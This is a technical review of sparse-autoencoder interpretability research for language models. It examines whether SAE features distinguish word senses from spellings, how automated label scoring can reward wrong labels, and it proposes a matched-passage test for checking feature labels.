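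The test uses only the strongest of the hundreds of features active on a token. The default ReLU SAE had 531 active features per token on average, and the JumpReLU versions had between 729 and 831. GPT-2 small's activation vector has 768 entries, so these SAEs are not very sparse. Bloom's SAE for layer 8, by comparison, has about 65 active features. If the strongest feature represents the spelling and the next few represent the sense, the SAE fails the test even though it distinguishes the senses. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest feature may reflect something unrelated to the word's meaning, and suggest comparing the whole set of features instead.

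In their one comparison of that kind, the cosine distance between the two sets of SAE features was larger than the distance between the original activations for different-meaning pairs. They take this as evidence that the SAE disentangles the meanings. However, Ethayarajh found that GPT-2's activation vectors all point in roughly the same direction, so the distance between any two of them is small. SAE features might be further apart than the activations for every pair of sentences, including same-meaning pairs. They would need to test same-meaning pairs to rule this out.

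Every input also ends with the pattern "The … means", so the strongest feature could be one for that pattern, whatever the word is. That feature would look like one for the word's spelling, because both sentences in a pair contain the same word. Adding pairs with two different words would show how often this happens.

The training data is also a problem, because Minegishi and colleagues by default trained their SAEs on WiC, which also supplied the test pairs. The first version of WiC has 9,686 pairs, or fewer than 20,000 sentences, so an SAE with 24,576 features has more features than WiC has sentences. Some features could become specific to a single sentence, perhaps one from the test. SAEs they trained on RedPajama, a large collection of general text, had higher recall and lower precision. But the released GPT-2 SAE was also trained on general text, and its accuracy of 66% is close to that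 of their own SAEs, so training on WiC doesn't seem to explain the overall level of accuracy.

The random baseline contains an error that doesn't affect its conclusion. Minegishi and colleagues calculated the probability of drawing one particular pair of features from 24,576, which is about 0.000000003. They should have used the probability that two random picks match, which is 1/24,576, or about 0.00004. With the correct figure, specificity is still almost 1, recall is almost 0 and accuracy is 50%, so an SAE that has learned nothing can have high specificity.

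A more useful baseline, an autoencoder without the sparsity penalty, did worse than the sparse version on accuracy, precision and especially recall. So sparsity seems to help keep the top feature the same when a word is used in the same sense.

### Features that respond to both senses

Ait Hou and Hwa examined all the active features on a word, not just the strongest. They used released SAEs for GPT-2 with about 32,000 and 128,000 features. They counted a feature as active on a word if it fired in more than 30% of the sentences for at least one of two senses. They called it sense-blind if it fired for both senses and its average activations for them differed by less than 0.5 standard deviations.

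| Layer | Active features per word (32k / 128k) | Sense-blind features per word (32k / 128k) | Sense-blind share (32k / 128k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.6 / 31.5 | 10.4 / 9.8 | 31.7% / 32.6% |
| 2 | 27.8 / 26.4 | 7.4 / 7.6 | 29.1% / 31.3% |
| 5 | 21.3 / 20.0 | 4.3 / 4.4 | 24.1% / 25.7% |
| 8 | 18.6 / 15.2 | 2.7 / 2.6 | 17.7% / 22.4% |
| 11 | 18.4 / 15.2 | 3.9 / 2.9 | 28.9% / 25.9% |

(The shares differ slightly from the ratios of the averages, probably because Ait Hou and Hwa calculated a share for each word before averaging.)

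In SAEs for Pythia-410M, with about 65,000 features, 19% to 36% of the active features were sense-blind. The range over both models was 18% to 36%. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that SAEs don't solve the problem they found in neurons, and that the sense-blind features represent a word form rather than a concept.

Many sense-blind features may be working correctly. A feature for singular nouns, for words after *the* or for the start of a sentence should respond equally to a savings bank and a river bank, and the label "singular nouns" would be correct for the first of these. Ait Hou and Hwa's count includes any such features, so the sense-blind share is, apart from sampling error, an upper bound on the share of active features that confuse two meanings.

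That error could be large, as it was for neurons, because Ait Hou and Hwa had only about ten sentences per sense. Some features that don't distinguish senses would be left out of the count by chance, and some that respond moderately more to one sense would be included. So we can't assume that the remaining 64% to 82% of active features reliably separate senses.

The check that Ait Hou and Hwa used to find form detectors among neurons could also show which of these features represent spellings. Their main example of a sense-blind feature, number 5132 in GPT-2, would fail that check because the feature responds to hundreds of words.

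In PS-Eval, the top feature was the same for 62% of different-meaning pairs. The results above are compatible with this if a word's strongest feature often reflects its spelling or grammar while many of the weaker ones depend on context. The SAE as a whole would then contain much more information about senses than its top feature does. Comparing a simple classifier given all the active features with one given only the strongest would test this explanation.

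### Are features better than neurons?

SAEs could separate senses imperfectly and still improve on neurons. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) compared the neurons of Gemma-2-2B with two of its released SAEs, which have about 16,000 and 65,000 features. They used concepts broader than word senses: parts of speech, types of named entity, news topics, emotions and the 14 categories of DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia.

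The first test measured how much the sets of the 80 most active neurons or features for each concept overlapped. For parts of speech, about 38% of the neurons were common to all four concepts, compared with about 18% of the features in the smaller SAE. The larger SAE had less overlap on every dataset.

Overlap ignores how strongly a neuron responds, so the researchers also compared the full range of its activations for each concept. Let $f_1, \dots, f_k$ be the distributions of one neuron's activations for $k$ concepts, and let $M$ be their average. Their separability score uses the Jensen–Shannon distance:

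$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. $D$ is 0 if the neuron's activations have the same distribution for every concept, and 1 if those distributions never overlap. Suppose a feature is either on or off, and is on for 80% of nouns and 20% of verbs. On average it is on half the time, so $H(M) = 1$. The distributions for nouns and verbs each have an entropy of 0.72, so $D = \sqrt{0.28} \approx 0.53$.

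The researchers averaged $D$ over all the neurons in a layer, or all the features of an SAE:

| | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | DBpedia | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| SAE, 16k features | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| SAE, 65k features | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

Features scored higher than neurons on all five datasets, and the larger SAE scored higher than the smaller one. Some of this advantage may come from how rarely features fire. Fereidouni and colleagues give a score of 1 to any neuron or feature that is active for only one concept, so a rare feature that fires on three words gets the maximum score if all three happen to be nouns. This would favour SAEs over neurons, and larger SAEs over smaller ones. Shuffling the concept labels and recalculating the scores would show how much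 of the advantage is due to chance.

A second experiment is less open to this objection because it measures an effect on the model's behaviour. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to suppress one concept without harming the others. Their method uses the size of an activation to estimate the probability that it came from the target concept, then reduces the activation by that fraction, so a probability of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the original value. They measured how much more accuracy fell for the target concept than for the rest. With named entities, the difference was 0.079 when they altered neurons and 0.507 when they altered features of a 65k SAE.

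Features did better than neurons in 38 of 40 such comparisons when the researchers reduced activations selectively, but in only 19 of 40 when they set activations to zero. The benefit of an SAE therefore depends on how people use it. A DeepSeek-R1 model showed the same overall pattern.

None of this shows that features separate word senses. *Bank* is a noun whether it means a lender or a riverside, so a feature for nouns could score perfectly on parts of speech without distinguishing the two senses. News topics are more relevant, since they tend to determine which sense of a word appears, but a feature that detects a topic doesn't necessarily detect a word's sense.

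### Do larger dictionaries help?

An SAE with more features has room for finer distinctions, so it might be expected to separate more senses. Minegishi and colleagues tested five sizes of SAE on GPT-2 small:

| Features | 6,144 | 12,288 | 24,576 | 49,152 | 98,304 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, layer 4 | 60.1% | 63.3% | 65.9% | 66.7% | 65.8% |
| Accuracy, layer 6 | 49.8% | 62.0% | 63.7% | 65.5% | 66.9% |

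Accuracy rises at first and then levels off near 67%. With 1,112 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the differences among the three largest sizes are mostly within the noise. Ait Hou and Hwa also found little change over a similar range, between 32,000 and 128,000 features. In GPT-2, at least, making an SAE larger than about 25,000 features seems to do little to help it separate word senses.

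Fereidouni and colleagues did find an improvement when going from 16,000 to 65,000 features, but they tested broader concepts in a larger model, so both results could be right.

Larger SAEs might not help, partly because of feature splitting, in which single-token features divide into context-specific ones, as Bricken and colleagues observed. Splitting could separate the senses of a word, but it could equally divide one sense into several features for different contexts, as it did with *the*.

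Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, show mathematically why an SAE combines some concepts and not others. In one of their examples, an SAE has two features to cover three concepts, both of which can be active at once. Let the concepts be money, the spelling *bank* and rivers. The SAE's error is the number of concepts it leaves out or wrongly adds. It could have these pairs of features:

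- one for *bank* and one for rivers
- one for *bank* and money together, and one for rivers
- one for *bank* and money together, and one for *bank* alone

The combined feature reconstructs the activation for a savings bank perfectly, but for a river bank it either adds money by mistake or leaves out *bank*. The general formula implies that the combined feature is better than the first option when *bank* occurs with money more often than without it. In a corpus where 90% of the uses are financial, it is much better.

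The third option beats the first when passages about savings banks outnumber all passages about rivers, not counting any that involve all three concepts. The SAE in PS-Eval seems to treat *ball* in a similar way, giving the common sporting sense its own feature and representing the dance only with a feature for the spelling. If other words follow this pattern, SAEs will separate a common sense of a word from its other uses more readily than they separate two rare senses from each other.

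The third option also illustrates feature absorption, in which a general feature does not activate on an input because a more specific feature already represents it. In *savings bank*, the combined feature represents both the spelling and the topic, so activating the *bank* feature too would reduce sparsity without improving the reconstruction. The *bank* feature therefore activates on every use of the word except the financial ones.

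Absorption can make a test based on ambiguous words misleading. A feature that fires on *river bank* but not on *savings bank* looks sense-selective, and a labelling model might well label it "riversides". But it could be a spelling feature with an exception for *savings bank*. Testing it on *shore*, and on other uses such as *blood bank*, would distinguish the two. A feature's failure to fire can also be misleading. A feature for financial institutions might respond to *lender* and *building society* but not to *bank*, because a separate feature has absorbed that word.

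A larger dictionary doesn't remove the incentive for absorption, because the sparsity penalty still favours one active feature over two. Mencattini and colleagues prove that, for a given class of SAEs, a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never improve the best achievable combination of sparsity and accuracy, and may make it worse. Their detailed results depend on the strong assumptions that concept directions are at exact right angles, features are simple sums of concepts, and there are fewer features than concepts. They don't claim that real SAEs meet these conditions.

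They also checked whether existing measures of SAE quality behave as the theory predicts. Of nine measures in SAEBench, none clearly did, and the one for absorption did about as well as chance. This is weaker evidence against the measures than it seems, because the theory describes the least polysemantic SAE possible at each level of sparsity and error, and an ordinary trained SAE may be far from that.

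Their definition of polysemanticity counts the combined feature for *bank* and money as polysemantic, because its direction lies between two concepts. But someone looking for word senses would want exactly this, a feature that responds to *bank* in its financial sense. Whether the feature is mixed depends on whether the list of concepts has separate entries for "money" and "the spelling *bank*" or a single entry for "savings bank".

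### Coarse and fine features

Feature splitting suggests that SAEs don't find canonical units, meaning a basic set of features that any good SAE would find. If they did, a larger dictionary would keep a smaller dictionary's features and add any that the smaller one missed.

*Disentangling language change* (Matthews, Dubreuil and colleagues, 2025) shows how far SAEs can split a single word. The researchers collected 210,305 sentences containing the French word *indigène* ("indigenous" or "native") or its plural from books published between 1825 and 1950. They ran the sentences through CamemBERT, a French model that uses the context on both sides of a word, and trained SAEs only on the vectors for *indigène* and its plural. GPT-4o wrote a label for each feature, and GPT-4o-mini used the label to predict which of six sentences activated the feature. The researchers called a feature highly interpretable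 if these predictions were almost perfect.

| Features in the SAE | Highly interpretable | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 63 | 6.2% |
| 2,048 | 108 | 5.3% |
| 4,096 | 281 | 6.9% |

These SAEs allowed eight active features per sentence. With 16, fewer features were highly interpretable at every size.

Quadrupling the size of the autoencoder's dictionary more than quadrupled the number of well-labelled features for the same word. The 281 well-labelled features for *indigène* far outnumber the senses an ordinary dictionary would list. Some of the labels probably passed by luck, since a grader that guessed would get all six sentences right about once in 64 attempts, or for about 64 of 4,096 features. But 281 features (6.9%) passed, so many of the distinctions are likely to be real.

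This detail helped Matthews and colleagues. They expected botanical and zoological uses of the word to be more prominent in the early 19th century, and ethnic, legal and military uses later, as France extended its colonial laws. Changes in how often the features were active supported this. A single feature for the word's use as a noun would have hidden most of the shift between these uses.

Lexicographers also have to decide how finely to divide a word's meanings, and according to Kilgarriff the right division depends on what the dictionary is for. In an SAE, the division depends on the number of features, the strength of the sparsity penalty and how often each use occurs in the training text. None of these reflects what a reader of the labels needs to know. Nothing requires an SAE's features to cover all of a word's uses without overlapping, as the senses in a dictionary are supposed to.

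Splitting one sense across several features is a different fault from merging two senses in one feature. If six features respond to *bank* in the sense of a lender, each in a different kind of context, each can have a correct label, although "financial institutions" would be too broad for any of them. But when a single feature responds to both lenders and riversides, a label that names only one of them cannot be correct.

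PS-Eval can penalise an SAE for making finer distinctions than the benchmark's labels do. The labels treat the clearing in the jungle and the gap between the teeth as the same meaning of *space*, so an SAE with separate features for clearings and gaps would have a false negative on that pair, even though the distinction is sensible. Larger SAEs are more likely to make such distinctions. The levelling off near 67% may therefore mean that the SAEs stopped getting better at separating senses, or that they are still improving but losing points for dividing senses too finely. Reporting recall and specificity separately for each size would help to decide between these explanations, as would counting a group of features as one when they all respond to the same sense.

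## Can the usual scoring of labels tell a sense from a spelling?

The usual scoring usually can't tell a sense from a spelling. It compares a label with a feature's activity on ordinary text, where most words appear mainly in their common sense. A label that names a meaning can therefore score well even if the feature tracks only a spelling.

### How scoring works

Most scoring methods give the label to a language model, the judge, and ask it to predict where the feature is active. They differ in what exactly the judge predicts. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced five scoring techniques that cost less than earlier ones, along with an open-source pipeline that later studies have reused.

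The older method is simulation, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced for GPT-2 neurons in 2023. The judge predicts how strongly the feature responds to each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real strengths. Suppose a feature fires on every *bank*, its label is "financial institutions", and the judge makes these predictions:

| | The | savings | bank | raised | rates |
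|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 2 |

The correlation is 0.90. If we add "The river bank was muddy" to the test, the real activation at *bank* is 8 again, but the judge predicts 0 for every word in the sentence, and the correlation over all ten words falls to 0.54. Simulation can therefore expose the error, but only if the test includes a sentence about a river bank.

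Detection is an easier task, in which the judge reads a whole passage and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in it. The score may be the judge's accuracy, its F1, or its AUROC, which is the probability that it rates a random activating passage above a random non-activating one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

In fuzzing, some passages have marks around tokens where the feature was active and others around tokens where it was inactive, and a judge uses the label to decide which passages are marked correctly. This helps to distinguish a feature for a topic from a feature for a word. In a story about a mortgage, a topic feature might be active on *interest* and *repayments*, and a judge with the label "financial institutions" should reject those marks. But a mark on *bank* in a financial passage is correct whether the feature responds to the spelling or the sense.

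Generation instead has a language model write new sentences from the label, and researchers count how many activate the feature. This can show that a label is too broad. If the label is "financial institutions" but the feature responds only to the word *bank*, sentences about credit unions won't activate it. However, a model writing about financial institutions is unlikely to mention a riverside, so generation will usually miss a feature's activity outside its label.

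In intervention scoring, researchers strengthen a feature and check whether the model's output changes as the label predicts. Paulo and colleagues report that this explains some features that the other methods miss. But a good intervention score, like a list of output tokens, doesn't establish what activates the feature.

### How a wrong label scores 0.94

Suppose researchers use detection to test the same feature and label on 100 passages. A positive case here is a passage that activates the feature. They draw 50 of these at random, and 45 turn out to be about finance and five about riversides. The other 50 are random passages that don't activate the feature. One of them mentions a lender without using the word *bank*:

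| Passages | Feature | Judge's prediction | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 with a financial *bank* | active | active | 45 |
| 5 with a river *bank* | active | silent | 0 |
| 49 on other subjects | silent | silent | 49 |
| 1 about a lender | silent | active | 0 |

The label's accuracy is 0.94. Its recall is 45/50 and its precision 45/46, so its F1 is also 0.94.

Suppose the researchers then test the label on 50 new passages about river banks. The feature is active in all of them, but the judge predicts from the label that it is inactive. A feature that really detected financial institutions would be inactive in all 50, as its label predicts. On the first test, a perfect judge would give that feature's label a score of 1, but real judges make mistakes, so it could easily score 0.94 too.

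If a share $p$ of the activating passages use *bank* in the labelled sense, and the judge is right about a share $s$ of the non-activating ones, then with equal numbers of each

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{p + s}{2}$$

If 99% of the uses in a corpus are financial and $s = 0.98$, the wrong label would score 0.985. The label scores higher as the other sense becomes rarer, for the same reason that always choosing a word's most frequent sense is a strong baseline in word sense disambiguation.

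Drawing more random non-activating passages wouldn't help, because this feature is active on every *bank*, so none of those passages can contain the word. The opposite mistake is to label a true sense feature "the word *bank*". Non-activating passages that use *bank* to mean a riverside would reveal that mistake, but a random sample of 50 passages is unlikely to include any.

McCann (2026) proves in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* that if two features have the same label and are active in exactly the same test passages, any score that depends only on the label and that pattern of activity must be the same for both. For example, suppose one feature responds to every use of *bank* and another responds only to its financial sense. If they have the same label and the test passages use *bank* only in the financial sense, their scores will be identical.

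McCann's own concern is features that share a label. Experts had labelled 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M by hand, using only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. On average, knowing a feature's label leaves 2.85 bits of uncertainty about which feature it is, equivalent to a choice among about seven features.

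Several features can correctly share a label, as when features in different layers all respond to plural nouns. One of McCann's proposed corrections is to divide a label's score by the number of features that share it, but this would penalise a label that is correct for several features.

The other proposal, discrimination scoring, is more useful for word senses. It compares a feature with others that are active on similar text. The judge reads one passage that activates only the target feature and one that activates only its neighbour, and should rate the first as the better match for the label. Suppose the neighbour of our spelling feature is a true feature for financial institutions. The first passage would be about a river bank and the second about a lender. Given the label "financial institutions", the judge would choose the lender every time, so the label would score 0, compared with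 0.5 for guessing. The test works only if the SAE has such a neighbour, and McCann describes the procedure without running it.

### Feature 5132

A label can also fail much more completely. Ait Hou and Hwa examined two SAEs for GPT-2, and feature 5132, from layer 8 in the smaller one, is labelled as intensifying adjectives and adverbs. Yet all the target words in their inputs were nouns or verbs. The feature did not distinguish between the senses of 232 of their 407 words, which they took as a sign that it encodes lexical form.

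But a feature that fires on 47.5% of inputs would be sense-blind for about as many words as Ait Hou and Hwa found, even if it ignored words entirely. Suppose it fired at random on that share of sentences, with ten sentences for each sense. For about 95% of words, it would meet their threshold of being active in more than 30% of the sentences for at least one sense. Its average activations for the two senses would differ by less than half a standard deviation about 72% of the time. Depending on how strictly they required it to fire for both senses, it would count as sense-blind for roughly 180 to 280 words, a range that includes the 232 they found.

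A feature this dense also couldn't identify a spelling by itself, because whether it is on or off gives at most one bit of information, and identifying one of 407 words takes almost nine. It could be one of many features that together encode spelling, but Ait Hou and Hwa don't test this. It may well respond to something common to many sentences, such as a grammatical role.

This one feature also has a large effect on the averages. At layer 8, the smaller SAE had 2.7 sense-blind features per word, or about 1,100 cases over all 407 words, and feature 5132 accounts for 232 of them, about a fifth. If a few other features are similarly dense, much of the apparent mixing of senses at that layer has little to do with spelling.

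Ordinary scoring might have shown the problem with this label if it used test passages from the feature's whole range of activation. Few of those passages would have an intensifier at the active token, so the judge would miss most of them. But the score could be high if the passages came only from the strongest examples, which the label presumably fits.

### Good scores from models that have learned nothing

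A network with random weights knows nothing about meaning, so if label scores measured meaning, its features should do badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the ordinary models and on several altered versions:

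- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size, either including or excluding the token vectors
- a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 randomly chosen features and then judged the labels, mainly by fuzzing. The trained and random models had similar scores across model sizes and layers, while the control scored much lower.

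The control makes the experiment relevant to spelling. In the random models, *bank* had the same starting vector every time, though the network had learned nothing about banks. The network in the control had learned a great deal, but *bank* had no fixed vector. A consistent vector for each spelling was therefore enough to produce good label scores.

Random layers don't necessarily destroy that consistency. Suppose the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists the few concepts present and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

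$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The same few concepts are present but have new directions, and an SAE may still be able to find them. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, but in a small simulation the sparse structure seemed to remain after those too. Heap and colleagues leave open whether this is the main explanation for their result.

Several features from the random versions of Pythia-6.9B respond almost equally to different senses of a word. The descriptions in the last column summarise the automatic labels:

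| Token | Activation in different uses | Label |
|---|---|---|
| *trainers* | tennis coaches 13.13, training simulators 13.06, sports shoes 13.00 | people who train others, units of measurement, abbreviations |
| *papers* | abrasive sheets 5.72, essays 5.69, vehicle documents 5.66 | written documents, such as academic and court papers |
| *Christian* | Hans Christian Andersen 22.13, religious leaders 22.00 | proper nouns and words linked to religion or technology |

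The label for *papers* describes a meaning that an untrained network can't represent. But the label would still predict most occurrences of the word correctly, because people write about documents more often than about sandpaper.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the average scores concealed. They measured how widely a feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

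Here $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the feature's total activation in its strongest examples. $H$ is 0 if only one token activates the feature, and 3 bits if eight tokens do so equally. $H$ stayed low in random models but rose with depth in trained ones, where some features had both a high $H$ and a good label score. However, $H$ doesn't separate senses, because a feature for *bank* in its financial sense alone would have an $H$ of 0, just like one for every *bank*.

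The experiment shows that a high average label score is possible without any learned meaning. This doesn't mean that SAEs find nothing meaningful in trained models, and Heap and colleagues explicitly reject that conclusion. They tested only one family of models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier reached a contrary result with their one-layer model.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made parts of the SAE random instead. In one version, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, they could move only slightly from those values, and in a third, the encoder weights that determine when features are active stayed random. The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 features:

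| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Label score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The label score comes from a single training run, so the gap of 0.03 could be partly chance. The partly random SAEs also had some training. An encoder can still learn to activate a feature on a consistent set of tokens when the directions are random, and a label for that set could be correct. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence against the labels than against the idea that high scores prove an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

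A simulation with known answers supports that second point. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 directions, some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs they tested explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones. If real SAEs behave similarly, a rare sense of a word may have no feature of its own to label.

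### SAEExplainer: training a labeller on activations

Two methods from 2026 label a feature from its direction instead of from example passages. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds the direction to a language model's internal activations at a placeholder in the prompt, then trains the model to describe it.

The model first learns to imitate existing Neuronpedia labels. It then writes six candidate labels for each feature, and another model writes four short texts from each candidate. A candidate's reward is the feature's highest activation on any of its four texts. The researchers pair the best candidate with a plausible one that scored clearly lower and train the model to prefer the better label. They do this twice.

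On 300 unseen features from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| Source of labels | Generation score | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default | 33.9% | 49.0% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5 | 54.5% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% | 61.3% | 71.7% |
| SAEExplainer | 58.4% | 68.0% | 76.0% |

The generation score is the share of new sentences that bring the feature to at least half its highest recorded activation. For the output score, a judge sees three sets of text and picks the one the model wrote with the feature strengthened, so guessing would give 33%.

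The design of the input score almost guarantees the blind spot. A language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. Its instructions are to use the label's own words in the first five and to make the other five "completely unrelated". The label passes if the first group has the higher average activation. If a feature fires on every *bank*, a single sentence with *bank* in the first group would be enough for "financial institutions" to pass, and the test would never include river banks.

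The generation score is also close to what SAEExplainer is trained on, although the two use different prompts. In a more independent test, three people used each label to choose between a passage that activated the feature and a similar one that didn't. They averaged 43.7 correct answers out of 50 with SAEExplainer's labels, 40.7 with Claude's, 37.3 with GPT's and 31 with Neuronpedia's defaults. Guessing would give 25, so the default labels helped only a little once the wrong answer resembled the right one. The similar passages didn't necessarily use the same word in another sense, so this wasn't a direct test of meaning either.

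A label can combine a spelling with a topic, as with one feature in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5 had labeled it as third-person singular verbs ending in *-s*, but a sentence written from that label did not activate it. SAEExplainer labeled it as film titles containing the word "Hates". A sentence listing three such titles, including *She Hates Paris*, produced an activation of 12.44, four times the highest value Neuronpedia had recorded.

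He and colleagues conclude that the new label identifies the exact trigger. The label is clearly better than GPT-5's, but their example contains both the word "Hates" and film titles, so either could be the trigger. Using "Hates" in a newspaper headline, and film titles without the word, would test each separately.

The reward may encourage labels that name a trigger word. When He and colleagues increased the number of candidate labels from two to ten, the generation score rose and the output score fell. They suggest that selecting for high activation narrows a label's meaning. If a feature tracks a spelling, this narrowing would improve the label, because naming the word is more accurate than naming a concept.

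### SAEVerbalizer: reading a label from a direction

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) use a similar method without the activation rewards. They add a feature's direction to a Gemma 3 model at the layer the feature came from, and train only the later parts of the model to produce the label. They trained the best version, which has 27 billion parameters, on 48,000 pairs of features and Neuronpedia labels.

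The researchers filtered heavily to choose those pairs. They checked 200 random features from layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B by hand and found no coherent pattern in the strongest examples for 155 of them. Of the other 45, only 23 had an accurate label, so 11.5% of the features had both a clear pattern and a correct description. This figure comes from one SAE with 262,000 features, and most of the failures occurred because the feature's examples were too mixed for any short label to fit.

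On unseen features that passed the filter, the new labels agreed with Neuronpedia's 52.3% of the time. With a stricter filter, agreement was 56.1% for features from the whole SAE and 80.5% for a group with low index numbers, which tend to have clearer patterns. Without the training, the same model's labels agreed at most 2.5% of the time.

These scores don't measure whether a label distinguishes a sense from a spelling. The judge counts two labels as agreeing if one is broader than the other or if they are closely associated, so "the word *bank*" and "financial institutions" would easily qualify. The reference labels can also be wrong, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge.

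Their individual examples are more informative. In each of these, the strongest activation was always on the same word:

| Neuronpedia's label | SAEVerbalizer's label | Contexts of the word |
|---|---|---|
| lasting, enduring, eternal states | forever | varied |
| introduces contingencies | sometimes | different topics and positions in the sentence |
| describing bad or unpleasant things | nasty | people, infections, substances, software |

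The older labels describe what the words mean, and the new ones just give the words. A search for "unpleasant things" would find the third feature, although there is no evidence that it responds to *horrible* or *vile*. The label "nasty" doesn't imply that it does, but leaves open whether the feature distinguishes a nasty person from a nasty infection. *Forever* has essentially one meaning, so we can't test its feature by changing the sense, but we can test whether the feature responds to *eternally*.

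Neither method uses tests designed to show how a label might be wrong. The system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) comes closer. An AI agent proposes competing labels for a feature, tests them with targeted prompts and revises them. The results improved on one-shot labels for Gemma 2 models. If the agent considered both "financial institutions" and "the word *bank*", a sentence about a river bank would be an obvious way to decide between them.

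## How can a label be tested by changing the sense and changing the words?

A researcher can test a feature's label by measuring the feature on matched passages. Some passages keep a word and change its sense, and others keep the sense and change the word. A few hundred short passages are enough for one label, and the main difficulty is choosing them well.

### Choosing the words and the passages

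The test starts from the feature's activity rather than its label, by running the feature over a large sample of ordinary text to find which word forms activate it, weakly as well as strongly. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) offers ways to measure how far one word dominates such a list. Lexical purity, for example, is the share of the 20 most strongly activating tokens that are the same word, ignoring capitals. If 18 of the 20 were *bank* or *Bank*, the purity would be 0.9. Under three such criteria combined, 1.48% of the features in a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small count as single-token features. Like the entropy measure that Heap and colleagues used, purity can't show whether a feature separates the senses of its word.

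The researcher then finds a second sense for each word on the list. For the label "financial institutions", the list might include *bank* and *trust*. The researcher tests unrelated senses first, such as *bank* meaning the side of a river. For related senses, such as *bank* meaning the building, the researcher has to decide before testing whether the label covers them, and should report the results separately.

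Four sets of passages cover the combinations of word and sense. They can't distinguish a sense from a topic, so the test also needs a fifth set, about finance but with no institution in it:

| Set | Example |
|---|---|
| Same word, same sense | "She had saved for years, and on Monday she went to the bank" |
| Same word, another sense | "They had rowed for hours, and at dusk they climbed onto the bank" |
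| Another word, same sense | "She had missed two repayments, and on Monday she rang the lender" |
| Unrelated | "He had trained for years, and on Monday he went to the stadium" |
| Same topic only | "She had saved for years, and on Monday she paid off the mortgage" |

The passages are similar in length and rhythm, so neither can explain a difference between sets. Each ends with the word where the researcher measures the feature, so a left-to-right model has already processed the clue to that word's sense.

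The researcher also has to decide, before seeing the results, how strong an activation counts as firing. If a feature's strength at *bank* is about 8 in the lender passages and about 5 in the riverside ones, it looks perfectly sense-selective with a threshold of 6 and sense-blind with a threshold of 4. A rule fixed in advance, such as a quarter of the feature's highest activation in a separate sample of text, prevents the researcher from picking the threshold that gives the more convenient answer. The average strength for each set is also worth reporting, since the threshold hides it.

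### Reading the counts

The positive cases here, for recall, are the lender passages, with or without the word *bank*. All the other passages are negatives, for specificity. The following invented counts show how many of 40 passages in each set activate four different features, all with the label "financial institutions":

| What the feature detects | *Bank*, lender | *Bank*, riverside | Other word for a lender | Unrelated | Finance only | Recall | Specificity |
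|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The spelling *bank* | 39 | 38 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 68% |
| Lenders, in any words | 38 | 2 | 35 | 0 | 3 | 91% | 96% |
| *Bank*, only as a lender | 38 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 51% | 98% |
| The topic of finance | 37 | 4 | 36 | 0 | 33 | 91% | 69% |

Only the second feature fits its label. The third separates the senses of *bank* but doesn't respond to other words for a lender, so "the word *bank*, meaning a lender" would be a better label.

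The spelling and topic features have almost the same specificity for quite different reasons, so the separate counts matter more than the totals. Specificity also depends on which negatives the test includes. If all the negatives were unrelated passages, every feature in the table would have a specificity of 100%. The riverside passages are hard negatives, meaning that they share surface words with the concept but lack the concept. They are the only negatives here that show the spelling feature responds to spelling rather than to the concept.

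Forty passages are enough to tell 38 firings from 2, but too few to show that a feature never fires where it shouldn't. If the feature's true rate of firing is $p$, the chance of seeing no firings in 40 independent passages is $(1-p)^{40}$, which is still 5% when $p$ is about 0.07. For 2 firings in 40, the 95% interval runs from under 1% to about 17%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 passages with no firings. These figures assume that the passages are independent, and 40 small variations on one sentence about a boat would provide much less evidence.

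### Hard negatives in other tests

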